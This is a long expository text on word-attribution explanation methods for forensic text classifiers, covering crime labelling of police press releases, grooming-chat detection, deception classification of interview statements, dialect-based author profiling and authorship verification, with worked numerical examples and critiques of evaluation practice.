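Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that explanation methods systematically select different classes of words, but that the differences shrink when researchers compare whole phrases. Some differences therefore matter less to a reader than a word-level statistical comparison suggests. If one method highlights "grams" and another highlights "cannabis" in "20 grams of cannabis", an officer would look at the same phrase either way.

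In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a neural classifier that detects toxic online comments. SHAP concentrated the scores on a few explicit words, such as insults, while integrated gradients spread them over many tokens. Grouping words into phrases would not remove this difference. For one harmless comment, integrated gradients gave its highest scores to "away", "war" and "to". Dhara and Sheth interpret the spread as greater sensitivity to context and note that it makes the explanation harder to read. It could also be noise, and they did not test faithfulness or measure how closely the methods agreed. Their published numerical examples show the two methods on different comments, so a reader cannot compare the scores word by word.

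The toxic-comment classifier labelled 94% of the test comments correctly, but labelling every comment harmless would have been correct for 92%, because only 316 of the 4,000 were toxic. Its F1 for toxic comments was 0.62. Dhara and Sheth found that wrongly flagged comments often contained a strong word in a harmless context, and SHAP helped to spot this. It might similarly help an officer investigating threats see that a classifier had flagged a joke because it contained "kill".

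### Testing the scores

Researchers can compare methods by checking whether the highest-scoring words really affect the classifier. If f is the probability of the label and k is the number of words tested, two common measures are:

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(top k words alone)

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the important words lowers the classifier's output. It also has a sufficiency score near zero, because those words alone keep the output high.

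Suppose a press release reads, "Officers found cannabis in a man's rucksack and seized the drugs and a set of scales." Method A gives its highest scores to "cannabis" and "drugs", and method B to "cannabis" and "scales". An invented classifier produces these probabilities for the label "drugs":

| Text given to the classifier | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.98 |
| Without "cannabis" | 0.97 |
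| Without "cannabis" and "drugs" | 0.30 |
| Without "cannabis" and "scales" | 0.95 |
| Only "cannabis" and "drugs" | 0.97 |
| Only "cannabis" and "scales" | 0.96 |

Method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, and method B has 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03. Their sufficiency scores are 0.01 and 0.02, so sufficiency hardly distinguishes them. The results also depend on k, the number of words tested. With k = 1, both methods remove only "cannabis" and get a comprehensiveness of 0.01, which makes the name of the drug look irrelevant. Researchers therefore often average the results over several values of k.

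The usual objection, which also applies to LIME and Shapley values, is that the edited texts are unlike those the classifier was trained on. Its output for "cannabis scales" may reveal little about how it handles real press releases, and a large drop in probability after deleting words might come from the broken sentence. Developers can check for this by removing the same number of random words. If that lowers the probability only to 0.97, general damage to the sentence probably does not explain the fall to 0.30. They can also train the classifier on texts with missing words, but they would then be explaining a different classifier.

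Another option is to replace words so that the text stays fluent. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues describe a version of LIME in which a language model writes the altered texts. However, the new words can also affect the classifier's output.

Deletion tests may also favour methods that work by deletion. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) measured comprehensiveness on four text datasets and found that SHAP and a closely related method did consistently well, followed by gradient methods. SHAP has an advantage in such a test because it also uses partial texts. The result is good evidence that SHAP finds the words whose deletion changes the output, but weaker evidence that it describes how the network processes a complete report.

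Stability tests explain the same text more than once and compare the results. If the top three words are "cannabis", "drugs" and "scales" in one run and "cannabis", "drugs" and "rucksack" in the next, the runs share two of four different words, a Jaccard index of 0.5. Methods that sample, such as LIME, can fail this test, while integrated gradients with fixed settings should give the same scores every time. Stricter tests change an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the town, or retrain the classifier. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.637 between token rankings from different variants of a language model. In one sentence, "extremely" and "poor" swapped places in the ranking half the time. This preliminary result concerns attention-based scores, but it suggests that an explanation may change when a police force updates its classifier, even if the classifier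 still flags the same text.

Stability is easy to achieve without faithfulness. A program that always highlighted the first three words of a report would be perfectly stable. Randomising the model can expose such a program. The developer replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, calculates the word scores again and compares the two rankings:

similarity = rank correlation(scores from the trained model, scores from the randomised model)

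A value near 1 means the scores hardly depend on what the model learned. For example, a method that gave high scores to any rare word would put "cannabis" near the top both times.

*Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports a related test that compares how a method ranks tokens for the predicted category and for another category. The correlation between the two rankings was consistently close to 1 for raw attention weights and attention rollout, but stayed below 0.05 for several methods that combine attention with gradients. On VIKING's classifier, an attention map for "drugs" might therefore look almost the same as one for "weapons". Passing these tests only rules out certain faults, since random scores would pass them too.

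The VIKING team could have run all of these tests on its 227 test press releases. Universität der Bundeswehr München names three quality measures, faithfulness, truthfulness and ranked faithful truthfulness, which it says calculate, for example, how stable explanations are when the text changes. It publishes no scores for the five methods and does not recommend one. It advises comparing the methods again for each field, dataset and model, and taking computing time into account. This is sensible, but it leaves a police force to do the comparison that the project might have done. Even the method with the best average score could still be wrong about the report used in a particular defendant's case.

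### What the demonstrator showed

The team built a web demonstrator for police users with separate views for different tasks. The view for press releases showed the probability of each crime label, coloured markings for people, places and objects, a graph of how these were related, and a map. It did not show which words had led to a label.

Word scores appeared in another view, where users could enter a text, choose an explanation method and adjust its settings. The demonstrator coloured the tokens and listed quality measures for the methods in a sortable table. The classifier in this view judged whether a text was positive or negative in tone, so the view could show an officer how explanation methods behave, but not why the crime classifier had labelled a press release "drugs".

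Maoro and Geierhos left word scores out of the press-release view, arguing that choosing a method was difficult, that the scores required a lot of computation and that they would overwhelm users. Computation was a serious problem for the part of the system that classifies the relationship between every possible pair of marked passages. With 100 passages there are 4,950 pairs, before the program removes impossible combinations, and each would need its own explanation. The four crime labels come from a single run of a different model, so explaining them would take much less computation. Maoro and Geierhos accept that word scores could help users trace these labels.

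They showed confidence scores instead and let users correct the labels, which is enough for sorting press releases that an officer can read in a minute. But a confidence score does not show whether the classifier relies on a shortcut, because a classifier can be highly confident for a bad reason. The study involved no stakeholders from outside the author team and no user evaluation, so it did not test the claim that word scores overwhelm officers. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich had planned for police users to experiment with the explanations so that the team could improve them before deployment. By the end of the project, the team no longer planned any direct police use because it considered this impossible with the substitute data.

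### Finding the chat but not the lines

The team also trained neural classifiers for three successive tasks on a public collection of English chats from a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators. The first found conversations that included a suspected predator, with an F1 of 0.986. The second separated the predator from the victim, with an F1 of 0.906. The third looked for the predator's suspicious messages, with an F1 of only 0.620.

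For every 100 suspicious messages, the last classifier found about 60 and also marked about 34 harmless ones. Its accuracy was still 96.1% because few messages were suspicious. The published figures imply that about 5% were, so a program that marked nothing would have been right about 95% of the time.

Detecting a grooming chat is easier than detecting every suspicious message in it, because a program can miss some messages and still flag the chat. Suppose a grooming chat has 10 suspicious messages, and a program detects each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. If the program flags any chat with at least three detections, it catches about 99% of such chats. If it also wrongly marks one harmless message in 200, it flags only about 1% of harmless chats with 100 messages. The program would flag chats very accurately while missing about four in ten suspicious messages. VIKING's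 conversation classifier took the whole chat as input instead of counting messages, but it could also combine many weak clues.

The message classifier had less information because it classified each message separately, and a question such as "are your parents home?" may be innocent or alarming depending on the chat. The labels were also harder to define. The competition's organisers supplied a list of the predators' pseudonyms, which is enough to determine whether a conversation includes a predator, but deciding which of their messages are suspicious requires judgement. There were also no training data for this task, so the team had to use 80% of the test data for training.

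A good conversation classifier may even rely on something other than the suspicious messages. The chats came from several sources, and if most of the grooming chats came from one of them, the classifier could learn that source's abbreviations or formatting. Word scores that highlighted these would be faithful to the classifier, but they wouldn't help an officer looking for evidence of grooming.

The figure of 0.620 comes from a separate classifier trained to find messages, so it does not measure the quality of an explanation method. Attributions for the conversation classifier would show which tokens affected its output, whether or not they were part of the offence. In either case, an officer would have to read the whole chat, because unmarked messages could contain the most important evidence and a few marked lines taken out of context could make an innocent person look guilty.

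### Swapping men and women

The team also looked for gender bias in the crime classifier. The press releases had no labels for the gender of the people involved, so the team could not use the usual approach of comparing error rates for men and women. Instead, it made two copies of the test data, one with only female terms for people and one with only male terms, and compared the classifier's performance on each. It found no significant bias.

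Replacing a word, such as "he" with "she", is a good way to test whether a classifier relies on a particular cue. It shows directly how the classifier's output changes, so nobody has to choose between SHAP and LIME. If the tester also corrects the German articles and endings, the text stays natural, which largely avoids the objection that deletion tests produce unnatural text.

The null result is weak evidence, and the team attributed it to insufficient data and to the fact that police press releases seldom focus on one person. The test set contained only 74 texts about violence. Suppose replacing male terms with female ones had made the classifier miss five of these texts that it had previously found, and find one that it had previously missed. Recall would have fallen by more than five percentage points. But if each of the six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at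 least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time, so the difference would not be significant in a standard statistical test.

Comparing overall performance can also hide changes that cancel out. If the swap made the classifier miss five assaults and find five others, recall would stay the same, although ten press releases had changed labels. Comparing the probabilities for each pair of texts would reveal these changes and smaller shifts that did not cross the threshold. Universität der Bundeswehr München gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the comparison could have missed.

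The task was also unlikely to expose much bias, because a word like "cannabis" points to drugs whether a man or a woman was carrying it. Gender might affect a classifier's output much more if the task were to judge whether a complainant was telling the truth. The swap did not test words for nationality or ethnicity, such as "Chinese" in VeriPol, and it could not detect bias in the labels. If annotators had been less likely to label an attack as dangerous when the attacker was a woman, the classifier could have learned this pattern and been scored as correct for matching their labels.

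## Classifying interview statements as truthful or deceptive

A classifier that separates true interview statements from false ones has to use less direct cues than the drug names in VIKING's press releases. In *Empowering Prior to Court Legal Analysis*, Spyridis, Younes and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier from DistilBERT, a small neural language model, and added a display of influential words for lawyers and laypeople.

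### Laboratory accounts described as police interviews

Spyridis and colleagues describe their data as transcripts of statements made to the police before court proceedings, but they also say that the speakers were participants in experiments at a single UK laboratory, who were told to report either a true or a false event. Apart from the label "police interviews", nothing in their description suggests that suspects, police officers or real cases were involved.

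The dataset contains 687 statements, roughly half of them true and half false. The team removed fillers such as "uhm", notes on pauses and smiles, and everything the interviewer said. The labels come from the experiment, which is a firmer basis than the single officer's judgement used for VeriPol. But one statement labelled deceptive begins with the speaker singing in Lichfield Cathedral, which the speaker may have made up or may really have done on a different date. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, warn that people told to lie may draw on similar true experiences, so the instruction alone does not establish which parts of an account are false.

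The team trained DistilBERT on 70% of the statements and tested it on the other 30% (about 206 statements). It classified 86.7% correctly, compared with 80.1% for a network the team designed. It detected 83% of the statements labelled deceptive, and 90% of the statements it classified as deceptive had that label. With a test set this small, chance alone could move the accuracy by almost five percentage points in either direction.

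### What the interface displays

A user submits a statement and chooses how many tokens to highlight. The program returns its prediction and the statement with the most influential tokens highlighted. Spyridis and colleagues expect this to help people understand and trust the predictions, and they suggest that classifying statements could assist with plea bargaining. They report no tests with lawyers, police officers or anyone else, so the evidence covers only the classifier's accuracy.

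The highlighting uses saliency scores, here the gradients of the predicted probability, which the team rescales:

score of a token = its gradient / total size of the gradients of all tokens

Suppose a three-token text has gradients of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.01. Dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 0.10, gives scores of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. Spyridis and colleagues state that their scores sum to 1. In this example, that is only possible if the program drops the minus sign, and the scores then no longer show the direction of each word's effect.

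Rescaling also hides how sensitive the classifier was. Gradients of 0.0006, −0.0003 and 0.0001 produce the same scores as gradients 1,000 times larger, although small changes to these tokens would barely affect the output. Every statement therefore gets a set of prominent words, even if no single word mattered much. The team did not test the scores for faithfulness.

### Lying, or the subject, speaker and experiment

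Spyridis and colleagues show a screenshot of the interface but do not list the words that most influenced the classifier across the test set. They also print the openings of five statements. The three deceptive speakers mention a Sunday, "that day" and a weekend, while the two truthful speakers both say their event happened months ago.

Five statements are far too few to establish a pattern. But if the pattern held throughout the data, a saliency map might well highlight "Sunday". The word could be a cue to deception, if liars named a day to sound convincing, or to the subject, if false stories were more often about weekend outings. "Lichfield" would be a cue to one person's story, and a habitual "basically" to one person's way of talking.

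The word could also identify which experiment a statement came from. Suppose the data came from two experiments of equal size. In one, 80% of participants lied and everyone described the previous weekend. In the other, 20% lied and everyone described something from months ago. Half of the statements would be false, so the dataset would look balanced, but a classifier that only distinguished "weekend" from "months" would be 80% accurate.

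Spyridis and colleagues do not mention keeping all statements from one speaker, or from one experiment, on the same side of the training-test split. If each speaker gave two statements and the team divided them at random, about 70% of the test statements would come from a speaker whose other statement was in the training data. This would help the classifier if both statements had the same label, because it could link the speaker's favourite phrases to that label. If every speaker gave one true and one false statement, recognising the speaker would not help and might cause errors.

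*The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) has since included these statements in a collection of 41 datasets. Its standard format has a participant identifier, so researchers can keep each person's statements together when they divide the data. Repeating the DistilBERT test with the data divided this way would be an easy check on the published accuracy.

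DistilBERT's accuracy of 86.7% is high enough to justify the effort. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 62% for data from offline experiments, the kind Spyridis and colleagues used. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 45% to 76%), but 86.7% is well above the upper end. DistilBERT may have detected unusually strong cues to lying, or it may have detected something about how the experiments were run.

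### Three checks on a suspected shortcut

Shortcuts certainly occur in data on deception. In *Semantics of Subterfuge*, Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) trained DistilBERT and other models to recognise fake book reviews, and three of them, including DistilBERT, got a perfect score. Earlier researchers had found the reason, which was that the fake and genuine reviews covered different books, so "Thriller" appeared only in fake reviews and "Stephen" only in genuine ones.

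A developer who suspects something similar in an interview classifier can start by replacing the word with one that means the same. Take the invented statement "I was basically at home all evening, and my brother came round at nine." The classifier gives it an 81% probability of being deceptive. Replacing "basically" with "more or less" lowers the probability to 35%, while keeping "basically" and changing "came round" to "visited" gives 80%. The alibi is the same in all three versions, so the classifier is responding to the wording. The developer should try several replacements, because "more or less" also affects the probability. This check doesn't show whether liars say "basically" more often.

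Testing on new speakers and cases helps answer that question. Suppose another participant says, "We rehearsed in the cathedral all weekend and I slept on a friend's sofa." The classifier gives this statement a 92% probability of being deceptive, but its training data contain another false account by the same speaker about the same choir. When the developer retrains it without any statements from that speaker or that experiment, the probability drops to 55%. One statement proves little, so she repeats the test for each experiment. If accuracy falls from 87% to 60%, most of the classifier's apparent skill came from recognising people, stories or experiments. She should also retrain it with the same number of statements removed at random, because a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself.

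The developer can also train a new classifier on the suspected words alone. From "It was a Sunday, so basically I slept late and then drove to my aunt's", she keeps only "Sunday" and "basically", and she does the same with every other statement. If the new classifier is 80% accurate on the test statements, and one trained on equally common words chosen at random is only 52% accurate, those two words are enough to predict most of the labels, even though they are unrelated to whether the speaker drove anywhere. The data therefore contain a possible shortcut, but the original classifier may not use it, so she also needs the editing check.

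Spyridis and colleagues report none of these checks. The test on new speakers and cases matters most for police, because none of the suspects they interview will be in the classifier's training data.

### Moving a classifier to new data

Researchers seldom test deception classifiers on independent data. Loconte and colleagues found such a test for only 24% of the 6,136 models in their review. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they estimated an average accuracy of 81.1% in cross-validation within one dataset and 76.4% on a different dataset.

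The loss of 4.7 points may understate how much accuracy falls on new subjects, because a different dataset can still concern the same subject, such as another set of hotel reviews. Loconte and colleagues also cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance when the type of lie changed, for example from false opinions to false intentions. A recent system that uses more than text also did poorly on new data. *DeceptionX* (2026) reports 56.4% accuracy for a model trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

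A classifier's score can vary even between test sets drawn from the same dataset. Samaradiwakara and colleagues trained DistilBERT on statements from American trials, labelled by trial outcome. There were only 121 statements, so a 10% test set contained about a dozen. The model's F1 was 0.78 on one such set but averaged 0.62 over ten different test sets. The researchers also claim that models trained on reviews would do much worse in legal settings. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, because they trained and tested each of these models within a single dataset.

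Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspect that much of the earlier success came from the way the data was collected. For their own dataset, they asked people to argue for a claim, such as that camels store water in their humps, and counted the text as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim. Within each dataset they tested, they trained classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. The classifiers had an F1 of around 0.5 on the new texts, about the same as guessing, while a neural model reached almost 0.8 on an older collection of sincere and insincere opinions.

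Velutharambath and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that models exploit patterns specific to one dataset. It could also mean that people leave more traces of deception when they argue against their own moral views than when they argue about camels. In either case, success with one kind of lie is poor evidence of success with another. A classifier trained on laboratory stories about weekends would be used on suspects who have far more to lose and who may say only that they weren't there.

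### How strong verbal cues to lying are

There are good reasons to expect some verbal cues to deception. According to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, truth tellers tend to "tell it all", while liars keep their stories simple and avoid incriminating details. True accounts therefore often contain more detail. In a meta-analysis cited there, people who could only hear a speaker judged 63% of statements correctly, compared with 52% for people who could only see the speaker.

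Psychologists often measure a cue by Hedges' g, the difference between the averages for liars and truth tellers in standard deviations. If half the statements are false, Loconte and colleagues convert it to accuracy as follows:

accuracy = Φ(g / 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For g = 0.49, the result is Φ(0.245), or about 60%. The table compares such estimates with other ways of judging statements.

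| Basis of the judgement | g | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human judgement | | 54% |
| Single cues counted by dictionary programs | 0.26 | 55% |
| "Exclusive" words such as "but" and "except" | 0.31 | 56% |
| Number of details that someone could verify | 0.49 | 60% |
| Several cues combined, theoretical maximum | | 68% |
| Analysis of content by hand | | 70% |
| Text classifiers, average | | 74% |

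The figure for human judgement comes from *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, and the effect size for exclusive words comes from *Verbal Lie Detection*. The other figures come from Loconte and colleagues. The classifier average is not directly comparable with the other figures, because most of the classifiers were tested on data much like their training data, and over 40% of the studies were about fake reviews.

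Other common word counts distinguish truth from lies even less well than exclusive words do. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that self-references, negative emotion words and variety of vocabulary were unrelated to lying, although researchers had examined each at least 22 times. Velutharambath and colleagues found that a standard "authenticity" score, calculated from word counts, was associated with truth in collections of opinions but with deception in accounts of people's plans. The same highlighted word could therefore indicate truth in one interview and deception in another.

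Some researchers doubt that even the weak effects are real. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* cites simulations by the psychologist Timothy Luke showing that a slight preference for publishing positive results could have produced the existing evidence even if no cue helped people detect lies. He also found that the more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence there was that it worked. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* adds his criticism that researchers had great freedom in how they coded cues and tended not to report null results.

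*Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* replies that the critics relied on old data. Nearly all the studies in their main source date from 1970 to 1997, when researchers mostly studied nonverbal behaviour and lies about emotions. Evidence for verbal content cues comes mainly from accounts of events in people's own lives. This is a good reply to a blanket claim that no cues exist, and it also limits what the camel arguments can prove about an alibi, but it gives much less support to word highlighting. The better-supported cues, such as how many checkable details an account contains, are properties of the whole account, so no single word in "I paid by card at the Shell garage at ten past nine" is a sign of honesty.

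### The case for and against such tools

The main argument for these classifiers is that human judgment is also poor. Loconte and colleagues note that professionals who assess credibility are unreliable even when they are confident. A classifier applies the same rule to every statement, can process thousands, and on average does at least as well as slower manual analysis. It also need not be opaque. In the meta-analysis, neural language models were only 3.5 points more accurate than simpler statistical models, so Loconte and colleagues recommend simpler models based on psychological theory for high-stakes decisions.

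The first objection to using these classifiers is false alarms, whose share of all flags depends on the base rate of deception, as it did for VeriPol. If one interviewee in five is lying and a classifier correctly labels 76% of true statements and 76% of false ones, more than half of the statements it flags as deceptive are true. Its errors may also be harder to notice than those in an officer's hunch, because a highlighted statement looks like the result of an analysis.

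A single label also fits many statements badly, because real accounts often mix truth and falsehood. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, therefore collected 2,088 statements with the lies marked inside them. A suspect may describe his whole evening accurately except for one stop on the way home. The classifier can then correctly label the statement deceptive while the display highlights words from the true part, and an officer who questions him about those words will miss the lie.

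Loconte and colleagues suggest a more limited use, in which software codes meaningful verbal cues without deciding whether the speaker is lying. A program could mark every verifiable name, time, place and payment. If it marked the card payment at the Shell garage, an officer could ask the garage for its records, and the answer would be evidence about the alibi itself.

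## Locating the author of an anonymous text by dialect

Police who receive an anonymous threat or ransom note may have no suspect to compare it with, so they ask a linguist what they can infer about the author from the wording. This is called authorship profiling. Fobbe (2022), writing in a journal of the Austrian interior ministry, lists traits that a profile can cover, including first language, region or dialect, education and age group. The purpose is to narrow down the circle of suspects.

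In one well-known American case, a kidnapper wrote a note telling a family to leave $10,000 in a "green trash kan on the devil strip". The kidnapper also wrote "kops" and "dautter" but spelled "precious" and "watching" correctly, so was probably only pretending to spell badly. "Devil strip" is a name for the grass between pavement and road. According to CREST's *Forensic authorship analysis*, an introduction from a British security research centre, people use the phrase mainly in Akron, Ohio, and this helped the police narrow down their suspects.

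### Regions of the German-speaking area

Linguists still do most profiling by hand, partly because neural classifiers are opaque. *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics* (Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić, 2024) tests whether word scores could make such a classifier useful. It uses posts from Jodel, an anonymous social media app whose users interact with others within 10 to 15 kilometres, so every post has a location. The posts contain about 240 million tokens and come from some 8,500 places in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

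The researchers divided this area in three ways. The first followed the national borders. The second also split Germany into north and south, a little north of Frankfurt, and the third split southern Germany again into east and west, along a line close to Würzburg and Ulm. For each region they drew 200,000 posts at random for training and 20,000 each for development and testing. They trained two neural language models, one multilingual and one German, and report these accuracies on the development posts:

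| Regions | Random guessing | Multilingual model | German model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 47.7% | 47.6% |

With five regions, the classifiers were right more than twice as often as guessing would be, but wrong more than half the time. An average post has only 11.5 tokens, and many posts probably contain nothing regional. The regions had equal numbers of posts, although Germany has far more German speakers than Austria or Switzerland. For a letter that could come from anywhere in the area, the probabilities would need a correction for the base rate, like VeriPol's.

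### From single posts to a list for each region

Roemling and colleagues used the deletion method to find the words that influenced the German model's predictions. They adapted a procedure that *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers* (Xie, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) introduced for pairs of dialects. For each test post that the model classified correctly, they kept the five words whose deletion most reduced the score for the predicted region.

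These five words are a local explanation of one post. To find out what the classifier had learned about a whole region, the researchers combined the results in four steps:

1. Remove every word that helped to explain posts from more than one region.
2. Remove every word that helped to explain only one post.
3. Average each remaining word's drops over the posts it helped to explain.
4. Keep the 100 words with the highest averages for each region.

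If deleting "Matura", the Austrian school-leaving exam, lowers the score for Austria by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in three posts, its average of 0.5 ranks it above a word that averages 0.2 over 300 posts, although the second word affected many more classifications. The list therefore ranks words by their average effect in the posts they influence, regardless of how many posts that is.

The first step can also remove useful dialect words. Bavarian dialects continue across the border into Austria, so a word common in both Munich and Salzburg may help to identify either region and then be removed from both lists. And because the program skips misclassified posts, a word that often leads it to classify Bavarian posts as Austrian can still look purely Austrian. *Extracting dialect-specific features from dialect classifiers*, the abstract of a follow-up project, describes a plan to include the misclassified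 posts.

### Words that linguists recognise

Roemling and colleagues found many words that a dialectologist would expect. The Austrian list includes "Matura", "Jus" (law as a university subject) and "Oasch" (a vulgar word for the buttocks, spelled as it is pronounced locally). The Swiss list includes "Isch" (is) and "bim" (at the). Forms of *gucken* (to look) pointed to northern Germany, and a standard atlas of German places the verb in the centre and north.

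Other words are less convincing. The list for south-eastern Germany contains "Ritter" (knight) and the names of some local beers, and the German lists include ordinary words such as "Vorname" (first name). Earlier research on Jodel found that "Möppes" and "Lörres", two slang words on the south-western list, are more typical of the app than of any region. The classifier treats French words such as "pourquoi" as evidence for Switzerland because French-speaking Swiss people use Jodel. It might therefore place a French tourist's post from Berlin in Switzerland. The researchers describe a large proportion of the words as regional but do not give a figure.

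In a study by Xie and colleagues, people who knew the languages judged about 89% of the top words for mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin to be specific to the right variety. This was an easy case, since the two varieties use different scripts. For Sicilian, the only annotator judged 45% of the words to be distinctly Sicilian, 40% to belong to both Sicilian and Italian, and 15% to be Italian.

### Place names

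On average, 14% of the words on the lists were place names or related words, such as "Zürich" and "Österreicher" (Austrian). On Jodel these are legitimate clues, because someone who complains about the trams in Zürich is probably there. In a ransom note, a town may just be where the victim lives or where the family should leave the money. The author may even have mentioned it to mislead the police.

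In an invented example, a classifier reads the threat "Hier in Wien kennt dich jeder. Guck dich nicht um" (Here in Vienna everyone knows you. Don't look round) and gives Austria a probability of 85% and northern Germany 8%. Removing "Wien" lowers Austria to 25% and raises northern Germany to 55%. This tells the linguist that the result depended on a claim the author chose to make, and that the remaining evidence is one northern verb, "guck". One verb is too little to locate anyone, but it is a good reason not to confine the search to Vienna.

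Roemling and colleagues suggest removing names before training but did not test this, so the effect on their classifier's accuracy is unknown. The 14% figure cannot be used to estimate it, because it is a share of the word lists, not of the classifications. Results for other languages vary. *MOROCO* (2019), a study of Moldavian and Romanian texts, found that names raised performance by more than 1% in some cases. Before names were removed, the strongest cues included parts of "Moldova" and "Bucharest". Afterwards, they included the word for "when", which the two varieties spell differently.

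*Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) reports that masking names changed F1 by at most 0.7 points when identifying varieties of Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland. The communities that speak these varieties live close together, and their media cover the same regional events. Jodel posts often concern the few kilometres around the writer, so masking names might lower a Jodel classifier's F1 by more.

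Automatic removal of place names also makes mistakes. In *Geolocating News about Extreme Climate Events* (2026), a tool for finding place names in German news often marked "Sonne" (sun) and adjectives such as "italienischen" (Italian) as places. Dialect spellings could cause even more errors, and such a tool might delete words a linguist needs. For a single note, it is safer to leave the names in and delete them only to test their effect, as in the Vienna example.

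### Checking a cue against a dialect map

Word scores are most useful to someone who can check each word against independent knowledge. An officer who saw "helmet" highlighted by VeriPol had no reference work to show whether the word indicates lying. A dialectologist who sees *gucken* highlighted can check it in a dialect atlas, and she can look up "devil's strip" in the *Dictionary of American Regional English*. She can keep the words these works confirm and discard those they don't, such as "Vorname". The confirmed words remain useful leads even if she distrusts the classifier.

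She can also check whether the classifier overlooks words that linguists already know to be regional. Xie and colleagues measure this with a pick-up rate:

pick-up rate = times a known regional word served as an explanation / times it occurred in the texts

A low rate for *gucken* would suggest that the classifier usually relied on something else, even in posts that contained the verb.

The dialect reference used to check the classifier has to be independent of the classifier's training data. Roemling (2024), in *Digital Methodologies in Forensic Linguistic Authorship Analysis*, maps the use of individual words on Jodel and estimates their use between the sampled locations. CREST describes how to combine the maps for all the words in a note, giving more weight to strongly regional words. Such maps are easier to explain than a neural network and more current than dialect surveys, which take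 years to compile. But "Möppes" would look regional on a Jodel map for the same reason that the classifier picked it out, so agreement between the two would add little evidence. An atlas based on interviews may be out of date, but it does not share Jodel's peculiarities.

### Short, disguised and formal texts

The Jodel study does not give an error rate for threat letters. Most Jodel users are students under 27 writing casually, whereas an extortionist may write careful standard German with few dialect words. A letter may also be much longer than a Jodel post and so contain more clues. Accuracy on real letters could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures, which are not broken down by length. Roemling notes that profiling works better for some areas than for others.

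The labels record where people posted, not where they grew up. A student from Hamburg who posts from Vienna is labelled Austrian, so if the classifier places her in northern Germany because of her dialect, the test counts this as an error. Police may want to know where an author lives or where they learned to speak.

The researchers also did not test texts whose writers had disguised their dialect. Anyone can add "Oasch" to a letter to sound Austrian, so the most obvious cues are the easiest to fake. "Devil strip" was good evidence partly because the writer may not have known the phrase was regional. Even an accurate classifier could do harm. Dialects can be associated with ethnic groups or nationalities, and Xie and colleagues warn that people could misuse the technology to profile these groups.

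### Verifying a suspected author

Once the police have a suspect, they need to know whether that person wrote the note. In authorship verification, a linguist compares the note with texts that the suspect is known to have written. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, developed a verification method called LambdaG that produces exact word scores. It replaces most content words with their part of speech, so that "the dog slept on the sofa" becomes "the N V on the N". For each token in the note, it then calculates

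token score = average of log [P(token | suspect's grammar) / P(token | other people's grammar)]

Each probability depends on the preceding tokens in the sentence, and the average covers many samples of other people's writing. The token scores add up to the note's total, so a linguist can colour the text by score without estimating anything. Masking removes place names, so a false mention of Vienna would have little effect. But it also reduces "devil strip" to two nouns, which would lose the best clue to the kidnapper's region.

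LambdaG was the most accurate method on 7 of 12 collections of texts, ahead of seven established methods. Its accuracy ranged from 70.5% on news articles to 95.5% on chat logs, compared with 50% for guessing. The method needs suitable comparison texts from other people. When the researchers analysed chat logs but used academic papers for comparison, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points.

Simpler methods can also work. In the Leiden master's thesis *Assessing the interpretability of word-based authorship verification methods for forensic applications*, van der Bliek (2024) reached an F1 of 0.85 on tweets with models that included logistic regression, whose weights a linguist can read. Van der Bliek did not test the models on forensic texts.

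Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, combine readable grammatical features with a neural network. The features give a similarity s between −1 and 1, and the network adds a correction r. On Reddit comments, the combination scored 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for the features alone and 0.84 for the best neural network alone. If the result is "same author", the share of it that the readable features account for is

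interpretability confidence = (1 + s) / (1 + s + |r|)

The interpretability confidence can be misleading. Suppose s is −0.2, r is 0.5 and the threshold is 0. The total is 0.3, so the result is "same author" with an interpretability confidence of 62%, but the readable features alone (s) would have given "different authors". An expert who explained the result using only those features would leave out r, which decided it.

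### The strength of the evidence

Forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | suspect wrote the note) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it)

A LambdaG total has the form of a logarithm of this ratio but is often far too large. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) report many totals between 50 and 100. A total of 50 would mean a ratio written as 1 followed by 50 zeros. They suspect that LambdaG counts every repetition of a habit as new evidence.

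Impersonators could fool a display that scores features by frequency alone. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and then wrote emails in her name. She used many semicolons, so he used even more. Judged by frequency alone, the semicolons would have pointed to Debbie. Linguists identified Jamie because the semicolons in the emails followed his grammatical habits, not hers.

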